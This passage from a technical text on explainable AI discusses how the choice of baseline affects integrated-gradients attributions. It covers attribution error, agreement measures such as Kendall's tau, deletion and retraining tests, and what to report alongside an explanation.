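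A correct total does not guarantee correct individual attributions either, because errors can cancel, as when the calculation gives one pixel 0.1 too much and another 0.1 too little.

### Attribution error as a measure of quality

Cui and Fan propose judging explanations only by the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output, which they call the attribution error. This measure would replace the two usual kinds of evaluation.

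One of these checks compares heatmaps with regions that people consider important. Cui and Fan object that this assumes the model uses the same evidence as people and uses it well. The other check removes features and measures the effect on the output. Cui and Fan object that this ignores how features work together, and give the example of a couple who have a child. There would be no child without the man or without the woman, so a removal test would credit each of them with the whole result, and their shares would add up to 2 instead of 1.

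Both objections are reasonable. To demonstrate their alternative, Cui and Fan explained the class scores of the object detector DETR for 1,194 photographs. They compared ODAM, which multiplies gradients by internal activations in a single step, with integrated gradients from a black image. They applied integrated gradients to the activations of two parts of the network, using 256 steps, and increased this to 2,000 where the error exceeded half the change in output. The table gives the errors, apparently averaged over the photographs.

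| Method | Error in probability | Error in logit | Minutes (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 0.983 | 15.85 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, earlier activations | 0.271 | 2.66 | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, later activations | 0.029 | 0.50 | 36 |

A high step count does not guarantee a small error. The error of 0.27 is large for a probability, and it remained even though the hardest cases had 2,000 steps. Cui and Fan suggest that later activations give smaller errors because the rest of the network is closer to linear.

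However, a small error doesn't make an explanation good. Dividing the change in output equally among all the pixels, or assigning all of it to the top-left pixel, would give an error of zero but no information about what the model used.

The error is also no help in choosing between explanations that are complete but different. When Cui and Fan applied integrated gradients at five depths of a VGG network, the errors in the logits were all between 0.08 and 0.18, although the heatmaps differed considerably. They regard all five as valid accounts of different stages of processing, which is defensible. The error doesn't help in choosing between baselines either, though these experiments didn't compare any, since they all used a black image.

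### Agreement across baselines

One can test how much an explanation depends on the baseline by recomputing it with other, equally defensible baselines. For a photograph, these might be the dataset's mean colour, a blurred copy of the photograph and a set of training images. If the feature rankings agree, the choice among these baselines matters little for that input.

Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two complete rankings. It counts the pairs of features that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs:

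$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{same}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When only the most important features matter, the Jaccard index is simpler. It is the number of features that two lists of top features share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of the lists. Two top-five lists with four features in common have an index of 4/6, or 0.67.

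Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, used both measures. They trained a network to recognise depression from brain activity recorded by 19 electrodes on the scalp. The network correctly classified about 91 per cent of 140 people, half of whom had depression. Šarčević and Frid planned to explain the network with two baselines: a signal of zeros, and random noise with the mean and variance of the training data. They ranked the electrodes by average absolute attribution and report that τ was "consistently high" in all five rounds of cross-validation, but they show the values only in a plot. Their results refer to "subject-specific local baselines" instead of noise, so it is unclear exactly what they compared with zeros.

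Agreement between the zero and noise baselines would be weak evidence. Šarčević and Frid normalised each electrode's signal to an average of zero, so the zero baseline is the average signal and the noise varies around it. In a linear model, averaging the attributions over many noise signals gives the same result as using zeros. Comparing baselines is informative only if they differ in ways that could change the explanation.

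The rankings also combine many recordings, and averages can agree even when individual explanations differ, as in Hentschel's experiment with digits. Someone explaining a single decision should therefore measure agreement for that decision.

Comparing attribution methods is not a substitute for comparing baselines. In the same study, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM had a τ of 0.93, so they ordered only about 6 of the 171 pairs of electrodes differently. DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, had a τ of only 0.36 to 0.44 with the other four methods, so it ordered about 50 pairs differently from each of them. Šarčević and Frid attribute DeepSHAP's lower agreement to the methods' different assumptions. But DeepSHAP also used a different baseline, 40 random training examples, which may account for part of the disagreement.

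With a random baseline, the rankings from two different noise images also need to be compared. If their τ is 0.8, a τ of 0.8 between noise and black is no evidence that black changes the ranking more than another noise image would. Averaging over more noise images should bring the τ between noise rankings closer to 1.

#### Comparing signs as well as sizes

Ranking features by the absolute value of their attributions can hide a change of sign between baselines. A mid-grey pixel, for example, can get +0.5 with a black baseline and −0.5 with a white one.

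*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* provides some evidence on how much signs matter. The researchers trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations in three variables, similar to a very simple weather model. Because the equations are known, the researchers could apply the formulas of several explanation methods to the true system instead of the network and use the results as references.

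Plain gradients and the methods related to gradient times input were almost uncorrelated when the researchers kept the signs (−0.08 to 0.02). With absolute values, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35, which made the explanations look more alike than they were. The study used only one baseline for integrated gradients, the system's mean state, so it doesn't show how the explanations would change with a different one.

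Each kind of attribution method matched its own reference much better than another kind's. For example, the sizes of the attributions generally had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other. The references show whether the network learned realistic relationships, and the match was poorest in regions where its forecasts were most accurate. An accurate forecast is therefore no evidence that an explanation describes the real system.

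#### When the baselines disagree

Disagreement doesn't mean that one of the explanations is wrong. The same paper describes an experiment by Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), who trained a network to estimate the global average temperature from a map of the year's temperatures. They explained its output with three baselines:

- With a baseline of zeros, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4 °C and not 0 °C. They covered the tropics and subtropics, which receive the most sunlight.
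- With the average for 1850 to 1880, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans.
- With the map for 2025, they explained a difference of only 0.3 °C between two nearby years and were small everywhere.

Each of the three answers is correct for its own question. Integrated gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical results with the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered much more than the choice between these two methods.

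If two baselines are meant to represent the same thing, such as missing content, it is a problem when their attributions disagree. Splitting each attribution into its two factors, the distance x_i − x'_i and the average gradient, can help find the source of the disagreement. Suppose a dark pixel gets an attribution of 0 with a black baseline and −0.3 with a white one. If its average gradient is similar for both baselines, the black baseline gives 0 only because the pixel matches it. If the average gradient changes sign, the model behaves differently along the two lines from baseline to input, and no general rule determines which line to trust.

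#### A comparison on tabular data

*On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) tested which of several conflicting rankings better identifies the features that the model needs. The study used five tabular datasets with between 11 and 561 features, including spam emails, card fraud and COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending. It combined four attribution methods, one of them integrated gradients, with six baselines. For each combination, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

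All four methods were sensitive to the baseline, and no baseline was best in every case. Constant values, blurred inputs, Gaussian noise around the input and the average over a sample of training data usually did well. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline, which is the valid input farthest from the original, often did little better than chance, although uniform noise had done well on photographs in Sturmfels and colleagues' comparison.

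Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the data. Uniform noise can be far from typical values in a table. For example, if a word makes up as much as 20 per cent of some emails but is absent from most, uniform noise gives it an average frequency of 10 per cent. The researchers had rescaled numerical features to an average of zero, so a constant baseline of zero would set each of these features to its average. This could explain why such a simple choice did well.

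The study doesn't report how similar the rankings were. Two baselines can produce equally steep falls in the F1 score while ranking different features first. The study also replaced the features with noise, and another replacement could have favoured other baselines.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test needs something to put in place of each deleted feature, so it requires the same kind of choice as integrated gradients. A linear model shows how closely the two choices are connected. If feature i has the weight w_i and the test replaces its value x_i with r_i, the output falls by

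$$w_i(x_i - r_i)$$

This is exactly the feature's integrated gradients attribution with r as the baseline. The test therefore favours whichever baseline matches its replacement.

For the function x₁ + 2x₂ and the input (0.9, 0.5), with pixel values from 0 to 1, a black baseline gives attributions of 0.9 and 1.0 and so ranks x₂ first. A mid-grey baseline gives 0.4 and 0, which reverses the ranking. Each score in the table is the sum of the outputs after the first and second deletions, so a lower score means the output falls faster.

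| Baseline used for the ranking | Score with black replacement | Score with grey replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Mid-grey | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Each baseline wins the test that uses its own colour.

*Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 attribution methods on a deep network, ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The deletion test replaced pixels in 11 ways, such as with zeros, noise, average colours or shuffled pixels, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. A vision transformer gave similarly unstable results.

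The paper also gives a proof for linear models, but one part of it is wrong. For a replacement that adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the proof claims that ranking features by weight, highest first, gives the lowest score. But this noise averages ½, so it adds w_i/2 to the output on average, and the opposite order gives the lowest score. The two-pixel example still confirms the general conclusion that the best ranking depends on the replacement, even in a linear model.

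In the ResNet50 experiment, the insertion test ranked the methods much more consistently. However, this test starts with an image made entirely of the replacement, and about 80 per cent of its score came from images very unlike the training data. The test may therefore mainly measure how quickly a method restores something the network recognises. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a more stable measure, but this did not solve the problem either.

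#### Removing information while keeping images realistic

A good replacement should remove the information the network uses while keeping the image similar to the network's training data. *Back to the Baseline* measured removal by how far the logits fell, and realism by comparing the network's internal activations for an image with those for the image's nearest neighbour in the training data. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also produced less realistic images, and none did well on both measures.

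Filling the deleted regions with a generative model makes the images look realistic but can put the deleted evidence back. Suppose a network recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the test deletes the snow, the generator may fill the gap with more snow. If it deletes the dog, the generator may put snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". Two very different heatmaps can also lead to nearly the same reconstructed picture, and so to the same score.

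The paper proposes a replacement computed for each network, an image that brings the activations of the second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. The search works on the image's wave patterns. It fixes their strengths r at the average in the dataset, which gives the image a typical mixture of coarse and fine detail, and adjusts only the positions φ:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi}\ \big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert^2$$

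Here h is the vector of activations, and the inverse Fourier transform 𝓕⁻¹ turns the wave patterns back into an image. The result doesn't depend on the photograph being explained, so unlike a blurred copy, it can't preserve the photograph's content.

This replacement was a better compromise than existing ones, but it didn't remove the conflict between the two aims. During the test, the image is part photograph and part replacement, with unnatural borders between them. The search may also fail to find the best image, and the images it found for nine networks looked very different.

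The model's output is not necessarily neutral, because the biases of the last layer can favour some classes. The image used in a deletion test could also serve as the baseline for integrated gradients, but the test would then favour that baseline. This may have happened with Tan's maximum-entropy baseline.

A deletion test is more convincing if it uses several replacements for the deleted pixels or tokens, preferably none that matches a baseline being compared. If one baseline scores best with all of them, the result is unlikely to come from a single matching replacement. The test doesn't show which baseline is better if the ranking's top baseline changes with the replacement. Planted evidence, like the shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues put into texts, avoids the need for a replacement, but it only tests explanations of models trained on data containing that evidence.

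#### Retraining the model

When deleting pixels lowers the output, the cause may be the lost information or the unfamiliar image. Hooker and colleagues (2019) proposed separating the two by deleting the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, training a new network on the altered images, and measuring its accuracy. Because the new network learned from images altered in the same way, unfamiliarity no longer explains a fall in accuracy.

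This solves one problem, but the test now measures how well a new network can do without the deleted pixels. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct explanation ranks the first feature highest. Deleting that feature doesn't reduce the new network's accuracy, because the new network can use the second, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. The opposite error is also possible. If the deleted pixels form the outline of a bird, the new network can recognise the bird from the shape of the gap.

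Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since comparing four baselines at five levels of deletion requires training 20 new networks. Retraining is better suited to selecting useful features, as in Bardhan and colleagues' study, than to explaining an existing model.

### What to state with the explanation

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* recommends choosing the baseline according to the scientific question and reporting it with every attribution. Readers also need to know what the attributions add up to and how much they depend on the baseline. The table gives an example of such a report for a photograph of a matchstick. Lerma and Lucas measured the outputs for the black image on VGG19, and the other results are invented.

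| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target output and scale | Softmax probability of "matchstick", 0.90 for the photograph |
| Baseline | Black image, preprocessed in the same way as the photograph |
| Output at the baseline | "Matchstick" 0.076, "nematode" 0.057, "digital clock" 0.03 |
| Number of steps and error | 300 steps; attributions add up to 0.819 instead of 0.824, an error of 0.6 per cent |
| Agreement across baselines | Kendall's τ of 0.71 with the mean colour and 0.48 with a blurred copy, for this photograph |

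For a random baseline or a reference distribution, the description should include the number of baselines and how the user selected them. For text, it should list any tokens that the baseline left unchanged. If agreement is low, as with the blurred copy here, showing both heatmaps helps readers see which parts of the explanation depend on the baseline.
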